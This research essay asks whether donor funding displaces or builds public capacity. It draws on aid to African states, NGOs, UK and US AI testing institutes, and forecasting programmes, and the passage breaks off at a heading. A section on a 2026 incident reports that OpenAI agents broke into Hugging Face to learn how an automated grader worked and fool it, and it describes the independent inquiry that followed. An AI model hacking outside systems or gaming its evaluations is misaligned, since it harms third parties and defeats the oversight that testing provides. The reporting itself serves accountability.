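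Jen Pahlka said in a ChinaTalk interview that American government has moved into the digital era only in leaps, and that it acts in crises. Her example was healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website that broke down at its launch in 2013, when she was in the White House trying to set up what became the US Digital Service. If reform comes mainly from crises, people who quietly prevent or soften a crisis may also prevent the reform by removing the pressure for it.

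But she also said that pressure often isn't enough. She used to believe that a bad rule would disappear once somebody showed how bad it was. She has since concluded that "there are constituencies for every dumb thing", because some people's business depends on the dysfunction. Where that is true, removing the workaround would hurt the public without producing any reform.

Her current project, the Recoding America Fund, uses philanthropic money to build political support for changes such as civil service reform. After North Carolina's legislature judged the state's personnel system unfit and asked the state's human resources director to propose a complete replacement, the fund supported that work with fellows. Donors again paid for outside help, but this help went towards changing how the state manages its own staff. An AI equivalent would be a fellow who helps CAISSI obtain permanent posts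 and better pay rules, rather than one who runs its tests for a year.

### Whether aid has weakened governments

The largest body of evidence on outside money and public institutions comes from African countries that depended heavily on aid. In a 2006 review, Todd Moss, Gunilla Pettersson and Nicolas van de Walle argued that large amounts of aid over many years could undermine the institutions that donors hoped to build. When donors supply much of a government's revenue, it has less need to bargain with taxpayers or maintain an administration that can collect taxes.

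Bräutigam and Knack (2004) had already tested the idea in *Foreign Aid, Institutions, and Governance in Sub-Saharan Africa*. They used ratings that a commercial risk service sold to investors. These ratings scored each government on corruption, bureaucratic quality and the rule of law, on a combined 18-point scale. For 32 countries between 1982 and 1997, they compared the change in this score with the average amount of aid, controlling for the starting score, population growth, income growth and political violence.

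Countries with more aid had larger declines in governance, but the estimate was imprecise and not statistically significant at the usual threshold. A country where aid was 17 percentage points higher as a share of national income, roughly the gap between Botswana and Zambia, lost about one more point on the governance scale. A very large difference in aid was therefore associated with a modest change in governance.

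In 24 countries over nearly the same period, each extra percentage point of aid relative to national income went with about a third of a point less tax relative to GDP. This result was statistically stronger, but the data contain at least one implausible figure, a fall in Sudan's tax revenue from 81% of GDP to 6.8%. The tax share fell by 4.3 points on average, but by only about 1.2 points without Sudan. Sudan may not explain the link with aid, because the analysis controls for each country's starting level, but errors of this size make a sample of 24 hard to trust.

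Ghana does not fit the theory well. Bräutigam and Knack describe it as one of the most heavily aided African countries, where senior officials spent up to 44 weeks a year on donors' supervision missions. Yet its tax share rose from 4.8% to 13.2%, the largest increase in the sample, and its governance score rose from 3 to 10, which equalled the largest gain. Bräutigam and Knack also accept that South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana used aid to build strong institutions, and they do not recommend that donors cut aid to Africa overall.

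#### Which way the cause runs

Donors may favour failing governments, as Roodman suspected they did with health aid, or they may reward improving ones, which would hide any harm. Bräutigam and Knack tried to remove both effects by predicting each country's aid from its population, income, infant mortality and colonial history, and using only the predicted part. The estimated harm grew and became statistically significant. A loss of one point in governance now went with a difference of 12 points in aid, instead of 17.

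This method works only if factors such as a country's earlier income affect its institutions solely through the aid they attract. Jones and Tarp (2015), in *Does foreign aid harm political institutions?*, call that a strong assumption. A poor country in 1982 might have struggled to pay competent officials whether or not donors arrived. Older history could matter too, since Broich, Szirmai and Thomsson found that the link between aid and declining bureaucracies in Africa weakens or disappears once they account for how centralised each society was before colonial rule.

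Jones and Tarp studied 104 countries from 1983 to 2010 and reached a more favourable conclusion. They combined five measures of political institutions: democracy, the number of actors who can block a decision, limits on the executive, judicial independence and freedom from political terror. An extra percentage point of aid relative to GDP was associated with an improvement of about 2% of a standard deviation in the following four-year period, and 5–8% in the long run. Steady aid for governance accounted for most of the improvement. Aid for industry and infrastructure was not associated with improvement, and some estimates were negative.

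They don't regard their results as definite proof of causation, but they see no evidence of systematic harm on average. The positive link was clearer after the Cold War, which may explain part of the disagreement. Bräutigam and Knack had also found that the link between aid and decline was weaker and statistically uncertain in the 1990s, although they couldn't show a real difference from the 1980s.

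The studies also measure different things. A country can hold fair elections and have independent judges while its ministries remain unable to hire or keep competent staff. Jones and Tarp chose their measures partly because data on bureaucratic efficiency were patchy. The risk ratings that Bräutigam and Knack used are closer to state capacity, so Jones and Tarp's later, larger study doesn't simply overturn their findings.

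The later evidence on tax is also less worrying. Paul Clist and Oliver Morrissey studied developing countries from 1970 to 2005 and found no robust evidence that aid reduced tax collection, and a modest positive relationship after the mid-1980s. Mosley (2012) argues in *Fiscal Composition and Aid Effectiveness* that influence runs both ways, because countries that tax well also use aid well. That would make the effect of aid look better than it is.

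The evidence that outside money generally erodes government capacity is weak. Bräutigam and Knack's explanation of how aid could do harm may be more useful than their average results. They quote a World Bank study of aid and reform in Africa on countries such as Zambia: "Once they understand that donors mean to set policy, ministries become passive." That could happen in one ministry without showing up in national statistics.

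### Citizens who get their services from NGOs

If outside provision weakens the tie between citizens and the state, we would expect people who rely on NGOs to think less of their government. Several researchers have looked for this effect and mostly not found it.

In 2012, Audrey Sacks of the World Bank used surveys from sub-Saharan Africa to show that people who credited donors and NGOs with providing services were more willing to accept the authority of tax officials, the police and the courts. The surveys were taken at one point in time, so the result could simply reflect that people who think well of one kind of institution think well of them all.

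Simone Dietrich and Matthew Winters avoided that problem with an experiment in India. They told a randomly chosen group that the United States had funded a health programme, then asked everyone about their own government. The information made little difference to how legitimate people thought the government was. Kate Baldwin and Winters later ran an informational experiment in Uganda, where donors and NGOs are much more prominent, and again found little sign of a general loss of legitimacy.

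Jennifer Brass found that NGOs and public officials in Kenya often worked closely together and that officials adopted some of the NGOs' methods. Contact with NGOs did not seem to turn Kenyans against the state and may have improved their view of it. Many thought the government had helped bring the NGO to their area.

These findings count against the fear that citizens will abandon the state, but they are weaker evidence on whether citizens will press it to do more. A villager who credits the government for an NGO's clinic may be less likely to demand a public one. Cesi Cruz and Christina Schneider found something similar when they studied a development programme funded by the World Bank in the Philippines. Mayors had little influence over whether their towns took part, but those whose towns did were more likely to win re-election. If politicians can win votes with services that someone else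 pays for, a rise in their popularity may mean they are under less pressure.

A better measure of pressure would be what people ask for, which researchers could study by comparing petitions, complaints and candidates' promises in places with and without an NGO. The Ugandan study of village health workers gives detail on staff and services, but it doesn't show whether villagers stopped asking the government to replace the workers it lost.

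### How much of this applies to AI

The argument that outside money weakens a government's incentive to collect taxes hardly applies to AI safety, because the sums are too small. In Bräutigam and Knack's sample, aid averaged 43% of government spending. Manifund's figures imply about $1.85 billion in AI safety giving worldwide in 2026, which is less than 0.03% of annual US federal spending.

The comparison is different for a single task such as testing. CAISSI had about $15 million for 2026, so donors can easily outspend it there. Their spending could make a legislature less interested in government testing without affecting the rest of the government, and a study of national institutions would not detect that effect.

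The research on legitimacy also applies poorly to AI safety, because few voters would notice an evaluation of an AI model, whether public or private. People notice when their local clinic closes, but if CAISI stopped testing models tomorrow, perhaps a few thousand people would notice immediately. Most of the pressure to build public institutions therefore has to come from legislators, officials, journalists and researchers. Donors employ a good share of these researchers, so they have more influence over demand for public institutions than an NGO has in a Kenyan village.

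That influence could work in either direction. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a legislator could reasonably have asked who would investigate. OpenAI could credibly answer that it had invited Redwood and METR. Without them, Congress might have noticed that no public body was ready to investigate, or OpenAI might have investigated itself and published less. Nobody knows which would have happened, but the episode shows how a competent non-profit could make the lack of a public institution less noticeable.

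American social services offer a comparison from a rich country. Greg Berman, who ran the Center for Justice Innovation in New York until 2020, told the podcast Statecraft that the city turned to non-profits after the 1960s and 1970s, when people had lost confidence in government programmes and the tax base was shrinking. He now thinks that "American governments can't function without us". Public money made up 75–80% of the Center's budget, so the state was still paying for services it no longer ran.

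In New York, confidence in government fell before non-profits filled the gap, the reverse of the order in the Samaritan's dilemma. But the arrangement has lasted about fifty years, which suggests that a city can come to treat outside provision as normal. Governments could likewise come to treat buying AI evaluations from METR and its competitors as normal.

### When outside findings create demand

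Donors also pay people to warn governments about the dangers of AI, which may increase the pressure to build public institutions more than free services reduce it. Legislators can't call for a new agency to deal with a danger they don't know about. Published evaluations, forecasts and incident reports describe the danger and give them material to quote.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that received about $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement in her State of the Union speech that September, then called for an international panel of experts on AI, similar to the one on climate change.

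The speech shows that work by a donor-funded group reached the head of a large public administration and that she used it to argue for a new institution, but not that the EU AI Office exists because of the donors. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the statement. Much of the statement's influence also came from its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and some of them might have spoken out anyway.

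In California, a donor-funded group campaigned for a law that gave a public office a new duty. Encode, a non-profit advocacy group, was one of the sponsors of SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

That is better evidence of crowding in than a mention in a speech, although the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had been working on AI safety for some time and might have passed a similar bill without Encode. The gain in capacity is also narrow, because the law entitles the state to receive reports but doesn't require it to employ people who can test a model. Legislators who know that METR and others can do the testing may see no need for the state to hire its own testers.

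Some invented numbers show how the two effects could combine. Suppose that, without donors, a serious AI accident happens on average once every five years, and that half of such accidents lead the government to create a testing agency. The chance of getting an agency is then 10% a year, or 41% over five years. Now suppose that donor-funded safety work halves the number of accidents, and that only 30% of the remaining accidents lead to an agency because non-profits can investigate them. The chance falls to 3% a year, or 14% over five years.

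If donor-funded findings also create a 5% chance each year that legislators act without waiting for an accident, the chance of an agency within five years rises to 34%. The yearly chance would need to be about 7% to make up the whole loss. Even at 5%, most people would presumably accept a slightly smaller chance of an agency in return for half as many accidents. The trade is worse if the donors later leave, because the accidents could return while the government still has no agency.

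We have no real values for these chances, but the public record could narrow the range. Researchers could read transcripts of committee hearings and budget debates, find each mention of a donor-funded evaluator, and record whether the speaker cites its findings as a reason to fund a public agency or its existence as a reason not to. Officials' internal budget requests would reveal more, since an official who drops a plan because a charity already does the work has little reason to say so in public.

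## AI testing in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023, and both have since had access to largely the same donor-funded evaluators. But by late 2026 the British institute had about £60 million a year and was still testing models before their release, while its American counterpart had $10 million a year and no permanent director, and had stopped publishing its research. This comparison is the closest available thing to a test of how donors affect government capacity in AI, though two countries are a very small sample.

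### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. At the time, the technology department employed one full-time researcher on such models, according to the taskforce's first progress report. Within three months the taskforce had hired several more and partnered with outside organizations including the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. Both relied mainly on donations, so donors had already paid for some of the expertise that the government turned to first, although public money funded the taskforce itself from the start.

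The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. It had about 30 technical staff by the following May, and the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, says it has more than 100. Its senior researchers came mostly from companies and universities. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Chris Summerfield, a research director, came from Oxford University and had worked at Google DeepMind. Leung has the clearest link to philanthropy, because before joining OpenAI she helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, which Open Philanthropy supported.

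AISI had £66 million in the financial year 2025–26, and its parent department, DSIT, plans to give it £60 million in each of the next four years "to maintain current operations" (DSIT 2025). If inflation is 2% a year, the last of those payments would be worth about £55 million in 2025–26 money, a sixth less than AISI had that year. The department's total research budget will grow faster than inflation over the same period.

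If donations were displacing government funding, the budget would shrink as donors spent more, but the timing doesn't fit well. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, ministers had already settled AISI's £240 million in June 2025, before most of the growth in donations. Manifund expects donors to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. The next spending review will be a better test, because ministers will then know how large the non-profits have become.

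AISI is a directorate of the technology department and no Act of Parliament establishes it, so a minister could merge or close it without a new law. It also has no power to make a company hand over a model. But it has survived a change of government, and that durability is part of state capacity. After replacing the Conservatives in July 2024, Labour changed the institute's name and some of its priorities, but planned its funding up to 2030.

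AISI also supports the non-profits. It wrote Inspect, a free software framework for testing AI models, which METR now uses instead of its own software. AISI also helps to fund METR and other outside research. Support has gone in the other direction too, since donors funded Cybench, which the public institutes use. If AISI closed, somebody else would have to maintain Inspect, and donors would probably bear the cost. In Britain, then, donors save the government money and public spending also saves donors money, which the simple budget model in an earlier section leaves out.

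### Three names in Washington

The Biden administration put the American institute inside NIST, the federal standards agency. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, first to CAISI and then, by October 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's figure of $15 million includes half of a two-year loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's £60 million is $78 million, or about five times the larger American figure and eight times the smaller. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. If that refers to technical staff, the American centre has roughly 30.

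The centre had a turbulent year in 2026.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The White House removes Collin Burns after four days as leader, and Chris Fall replaces him |
| May | The Commerce Department deletes a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI |
| June | The administration stops the centre from publishing its assessments of models; a House committee approves a bill to put the centre into law |
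| July | Fall resigns |
| October | News reports describe a plan to move three senior officials to the White House |
| November | The centre still has no permanent director |

Fall had been a vice-president of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, and then an adviser in the Commerce Department. A department official said everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Raman was still doing both jobs more than three months later.

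#### How quiet the centre became

The centre continued to publish some reports after June, when the ban began according to Transformer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out later that month. Both assess Chinese models that their developers planned to let anyone download. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that the centre's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, even though the administration had asked for this in its own AI plan. The ban therefore seems to have applied at first to American models and to certain subjects. By November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, described it as a general halt to the centre's published research.

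The US government may know a good deal more about AI models than it publishes. In a letter to the White House, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) described an executive order of 2 June that requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some American testing capacity may have moved to the security agencies. If so, the government has lost less capacity than CAISI's troubles suggest, but the public has less information. Outsiders cannot check whether this has happened.

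The centre lacked influence more than expertise. Transformer describes its staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but nobody in government has to listen to them. The centre seems to have tested one of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, only days before the administration imposed export controls on both. Its findings had little influence on the decision, which senior officials and business leaders were fighting over. The Commerce Department had both the legal power to restrict a model and a team that could evaluate it, but it made little use of the team.

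The administration says it is bringing the centre closer to the White House because coordination has been poor. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the three officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think the centre will gain influence, and possibly money, from being closer to the president.

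#### The bill in Congress

The centre has no basis in statute, but the House bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would give it one. The bill began as part of a much larger proposal by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), their 269-page draft would have offered the centre $100 million and, for three years, overridden state laws on developing AI models. Most Democrats disliked the section on state laws, so the sponsors tried to pass other parts separately. Obernolte introduced the bill on the centre on 18 June.

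A week later the House science committee unanimously approved the bill, which would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment. Transformer explains that House rules stop committees from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million. Obernolte also proposed lifting the limit on how many technical experts the centre may hire, but withdrew that too. Congress would still have to provide the authorised money in a separate bill.

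The bill then seems to have slowed. PolicyRisk (2026), a service that tracks legislation, listed a further Republican cosponsor in July but no roll-call vote by late August. In November the Associated Press still reported the centre's funding as $10 million a year.

No politician quoted in these debates argued that non-profits make the centre unnecessary. Members of the committee disagreed about procedure and admitted that they didn't know how much money the centre needs. Budd argued almost the opposite of displacement, writing that the United States has a healthy community of outside evaluators and that the centre should keep publishing because its reports help them. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. These statements count slightly against displacement, but a member who thinks METR makes the centre redundant could vote for a small budget without saying so.

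### Buying expertise in Brussels

The EU AI Office buys much of its technical help. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of assistance with AI safety on six subjects, including loss of control, on which METR advises the office. The office can put this help to use because the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and access to models, appoint independent experts to evaluate them, and fine companies. Buying advice may still leave the office dependent on its suppliers. It builds capacity only if the office employs people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one and could change supplier if necessary.

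### What each kind of evaluator can do

Public evaluators in Britain and the United States cannot inspect AI companies' systems at will.

| Evaluator | Can it compel access? | Does it see classified information? | How does it get access to models? | Who can hold back its findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No | Yes | Agreements with companies, often before release | Ministers |
| CAISSI | No | Yes, though other agencies lead on classified tests | Agreements with companies, or public release | Commerce Department and White House |
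| EU AI Office | Yes | Little, since member states hold most intelligence | Legal request or agreement | The Commission |
| METR and Redwood | No | Not normally | Company consent or public release | The company, for what it shares in confidence |
| Commercial evaluators | No | Only under a suitable government contract | Contract or public release | Often the client |

In practice, AISI and METR differ most in what they know and whom they can tell. An AISI tester can learn from the intelligence services which hacking skills hostile groups lack, then check whether a model supplies them. METR normally has to guess. AISI can also take a worrying result to the National Cyber Security Centre before anyone publishes it. METR can publish its own research even when a minister would prefer silence, and it can criticise a government's policy, which civil servants can't do in public.

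Even without legal powers, some public bodies seem to get more access and influence than others. In mid-2026 the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by the American centre. Both companies are American, so the US government might have been expected to have the advantage. Differences in budget and staff probably explain part of the gap.

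Companies that build AI tests for governments complicate the argument about donors. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed under a 2025 agreement with the American centre. The government chose the subject. Scale's head of policy said that governments need tests the models have never seen, because models learn from widely shared tests. The head of policy also said that Scale could build more unseen tests to provide "a true governmentwide testing capacity".

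If donors withdrew, a government wouldn't necessarily hire its own testers. It might buy the work from a company like Scale, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. Anyone worried that donor-funded evaluators are taking the state's place would presumably worry more about an evaluator partly owned by a company whose models need testing.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI found evidence on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. On the same day, just as the breach became public, the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall had resigned as director of the American centre.

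The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR was already calling for outsiders to investigate the most serious cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions. OpenAI agreed to such an investigation on 29 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood joined them under a contract with METR.

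OpenAI did not pay METR or Redwood, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models to analyse the evidence. Donors in effect covered the staff time. METR is funded mostly by donations, and TNW reports that Redwood had received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. The free computing, for six days' work, was worth 4% of the American centre's annual appropriation. A public agency doing the same inquiry would have had to find that money or accept free use of the models too.

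OpenAI planned to host the investigators on its premises for two days, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the evidence. By the end they had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they had spoken with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, and they had to ask for data because they could not search the company's systems themselves.

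OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. Wijk and colleagues could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the company's planned repairs were good enough. A government deciding whether to let OpenAI continue would want to know all four of those things.

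OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They stand by their findings, but disclose that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Investigators who work by consent and can't compel cooperation have to consider whether companies will invite them again.

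The inquiry was still valuable. Many news reports had described the breach as an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) explains that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic marking worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's account drew on the investigators' analysis, but OpenAI did not show the investigators the account before publishing it.

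#### Who would have investigated otherwise

OpenAI would probably have had some outside help even without METR and Redwood, since its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also lists CrowdStrike, a commercial security firm, among the company's advisers. CrowdStrike could check how the agents got in. An independent published account of why the agents behaved as they did would have been less likely, because few people outside the AI companies have the skill to write one. The American centre had some of those people but no right to see the evidence. In that month, at least, the non-profits seem to have added something the government would not otherwise have produced.

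The longer-term effect is harder to judge. Legislators could see the report as proof that voluntary inquiries work well enough, or see its list of excluded questions as a reason to give a public body the power to ask them. The breach itself created political demand for new rules. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam responded by pressing for rules on keeping AI systems contained. But the article appeared two days before the investigators' report, so it can't show whether the report increased or reduced that demand.

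### Displacement, seeding or politics

The history of the two institutes can be read as displacement, with governments able to get by with small agencies because donors pay METR and Redwood to do difficult evaluations. In support of this reading, the American centre has a tiny budget, and AISI's budget will fall in real terms while the non-profits expand. Resolution's recruitment of senior AISI researchers also supports it, though that concerns staff and not budgets.

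However, the American budget was small before the donors' recent growth. Congress has provided about $10 million a year since 2024, when METR was a small team that few members of Congress would have heard of. A plentiful supply of donor-funded testing also cannot easily explain why Britain chose to pay several times as much as the United States for its own testing. British ministers knew about METR from the start because their taskforce worked with it.

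There is better evidence that donors helped to build public capacity. The British taskforce used donor-funded groups within months of its creation, Leung had worked at a donor-funded research centre, and Paul Christiano came to the American institute after founding a non-profit. This probably saved the governments some time, because a government with one researcher in June and models to test before a November summit is much better off if an outside team already knows how to test them.

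But it is easy to give donors too much credit for creating the institutes. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the following spring any prime minister might have taken up AI. Most of AISI's money was public, and many of its recruits came from companies that would have trained them anyway. Without donors, Britain might still have set up an institute, but a little later and with less focus on loss of control. If so, donors did crowd in government capacity, though modestly.

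Political decisions explain most of the difference between the two countries. AISI had the support of the prime minister's office under two parties. In Washington, the White House removed Burns as a leader of the centre, partly, it seems, out of hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. It also stopped the centre's reports and brought its managers closer to the White House. Nobody has reported that officials did any of this because non-profits could carry on the work. The politics may have had some connection to donors, since critics have accused Coefficient's grantees of having too much influence over federal AI policy. A donor's support could make a public body more vulnerable if opponents come to see the body as controlled by the donor. However, the accounts of Burns's removal suggest that the reason was his link to Anthropic, not a link to a donor.

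#### What two cases can show

Even if politics explains why Britain's institute is stronger than the American centre, donors could have had a large effect on both. Suppose AISI has 100 technical staff and the centre has 30.

| Effect of donors in each country | AISI without donors | American centre without donors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 posts lost | 120 | 50 | 70 |
| No effect | 100 | 30 | 70 |
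| 20 posts gained | 80 | 10 | 70 |

The gap is 70 in every row. Comparing two countries exposed to the same donors reveals the effect of whatever differs between them, such as politics, but cancels out whatever they share, including the donors. The British case can therefore show that a government can build a serious testing body while donor-funded evaluators flourish, but that body might have been larger without them.

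American officials have had somewhat more donor-funded help available to them than British officials, because METR and Redwood are in California and Horizon places its fellows in Washington. If displacement increases with exposure to such help, donors could account for some of the gap between the two countries. AI companies are also concentrated in the United States and compete for the same people, which makes the donors' effect harder to isolate.

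Japan, Canada and Singapore also have public AI safety institutes, but fewer donor-funded evaluators nearby. Displacement would look more likely if governments with little local philanthropy consistently built larger institutes relative to their resources and their concern about AI. Governments can use tests published in other countries, so no country is completely free of donors' influence. But local differences in hiring, secondments and policy advice could still help show whether displacement occurs.

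### Outside evaluators as insurance

Good non-profit evaluators can still give the public some information about AI models when a government body stops publishing, as the American centre largely did in 2026. METR continued to publish, and the Hugging Face inquiry appeared in August, while members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped making its reports public. This is a real benefit of funding evaluators outside government, even if they are no better than civil servants, because they can publish when civil servants are not free to.

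Another country's government can provide some of the same protection. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and was preparing to test Kimi K3 in the same way. American readers could use those results as easily as British readers could.

Non-profits offer less protection if they tend to lose their access when the public body stops publishing. Suppose the public body publishes nothing in one year out of five, and companies shut out the non-profits in one year out of four. If the two events are unrelated, nobody with inside access publishes anything in 5% of years. But companies may cooperate with METR partly to persuade governments that regulation is unnecessary. If a government that silences its own testers also stops threatening to regulate, companies have less reason to let non-profits in. If companies shut out the non-profits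 in half of the years when the public body publishes nothing, the figure doubles to 10%.

Non-profits could lose funding and access at the same time, because future donations depend heavily on the wealth of the AI companies that grant that access. They also can't replace some government capacities. METR can't replace the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers or order OpenAI to open its systems. In 2026 the non-profits could tell the public what OpenAI's agents had done, but nobody had authorised them to check whether the company had made a repeat unlikely.

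A law could make their access more reliable. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would require large AI developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Obernolte's office. Their earlier draft would have had the American centre license the auditors. Under that arrangement, non-profits could do much of the technical work while the government decided who was competent to do it. Companies would no longer choose whether to have an auditor. The centre would need enough experts of its own to judge the auditors, which is hard with $10 million a year and no vacancies.

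## Forecasting: publicly funded research that donors continued

The American government paid for the founding research on forecasting in the early 2010s but made little use of it afterwards, while donors have spent millions continuing it. This is mostly the reverse of AI testing, where donors paid for much of the early work and governments came later. Donors clearly didn't stop the government from funding the original research, but they may have made it easier for agencies not to build their own forecasting teams.

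### IARPA's tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a programme in 2010 to improve their forecasts by combining many people's judgments. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* lists past performance, expertise and cognitive style among the possible signs of whose judgment deserves more weight. To test these, IARPA ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which five research teams and a control group estimated the probabilities of hundreds of possible events.

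The intelligence agencies chose the questions, which covered subjects such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions looked between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers avoided any whose answer seemed nearly certain. One asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013, which set a deadline and a test clear enough to leave little room for dispute about the answer.

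IARPA scored the answers with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for each possible outcome. If a forecaster gives the incident a 70% chance, and so gives 30% to its not happening, and it does happen, the score is

(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.98 if it doesn't happen. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who always answers 50% scores 0.5, and one who is certain and wrong scores 2. Exaggerating makes the average score worse, because someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect 0.42 by saying so and 0.6 by claiming certainty.

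Scores accumulated over the life of each question, so it also helped to be right early. If a question is open for 100 days and the event then happens, a forecaster who says 60% for the first 50 days and 90% for the rest averages 0.17, while one who starts at 50% instead averages 0.26.

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best methods gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts. The project trained people to resist common biases and to start from how often similar events had happened before. It also put forecasters in teams and gave extra weight to the predictions of the most accurate forecasters, whom it called superforecasters.

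### The American prediction market

In 2010 the US intelligence agencies also opened a prediction market on their classified network. Participants used points instead of money to trade shares in possible events, and a share's price served as an estimate of the event's probability. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts there, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

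Stastny and Lehner found in 2018 that the market's forecasts were more accurate than those in ordinary intelligence reports. A reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is* (2019), objected that the comparison was uneven. Analysts who write reports often answer an urgent request and may have no chance to revise, whereas market participants could learn from regular feedback on their accuracy. The participants had also chosen to take part, so they may already have been better forecasters. These objections leave open how much the market itself improved accuracy, but an agency that mainly wanted good forecasts could have used the market's forecasts regardless of why they were accurate.

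Few analysts used the prediction market. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that analysts cited it in 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime, or once for every 10,000 to 19,000 forecasts. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, took over the market for a time, then returned it to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished product was not a research agency's job, and the funding ran out in 2020.

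The tournament's methods had a slightly greater lasting effect, since the agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material to analysts. But none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include forecasts from its polls in a finished report.

### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

Britain opened its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, the same year the American market closed. *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (The Economist, 2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on to estimate the chance that China would invade Taiwan by a certain date, or how far Covid rates would fall. By February 2023 the platform had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023), a donor-funded American forecasting programme.

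The two programmes agreed to ask their separate forecasters the same questions, on subjects including AI, and compare the answers. The British government already had its own forecasts and used the donor-funded ones to check them, which is some evidence that the two were complements.

In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) looked for a company to supply and manage off-the-shelf forecasting software for questions "related to analysis and assessment". Buying the software needn't weaken the government's own capacity if officials still choose the questions and make many of the forecasts. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government, still says it leads crowd forecasting work. Ministers may not pay attention to the forecasts, however, since the American market had very few readers despite having thousands of participants.

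### A platform with three homes

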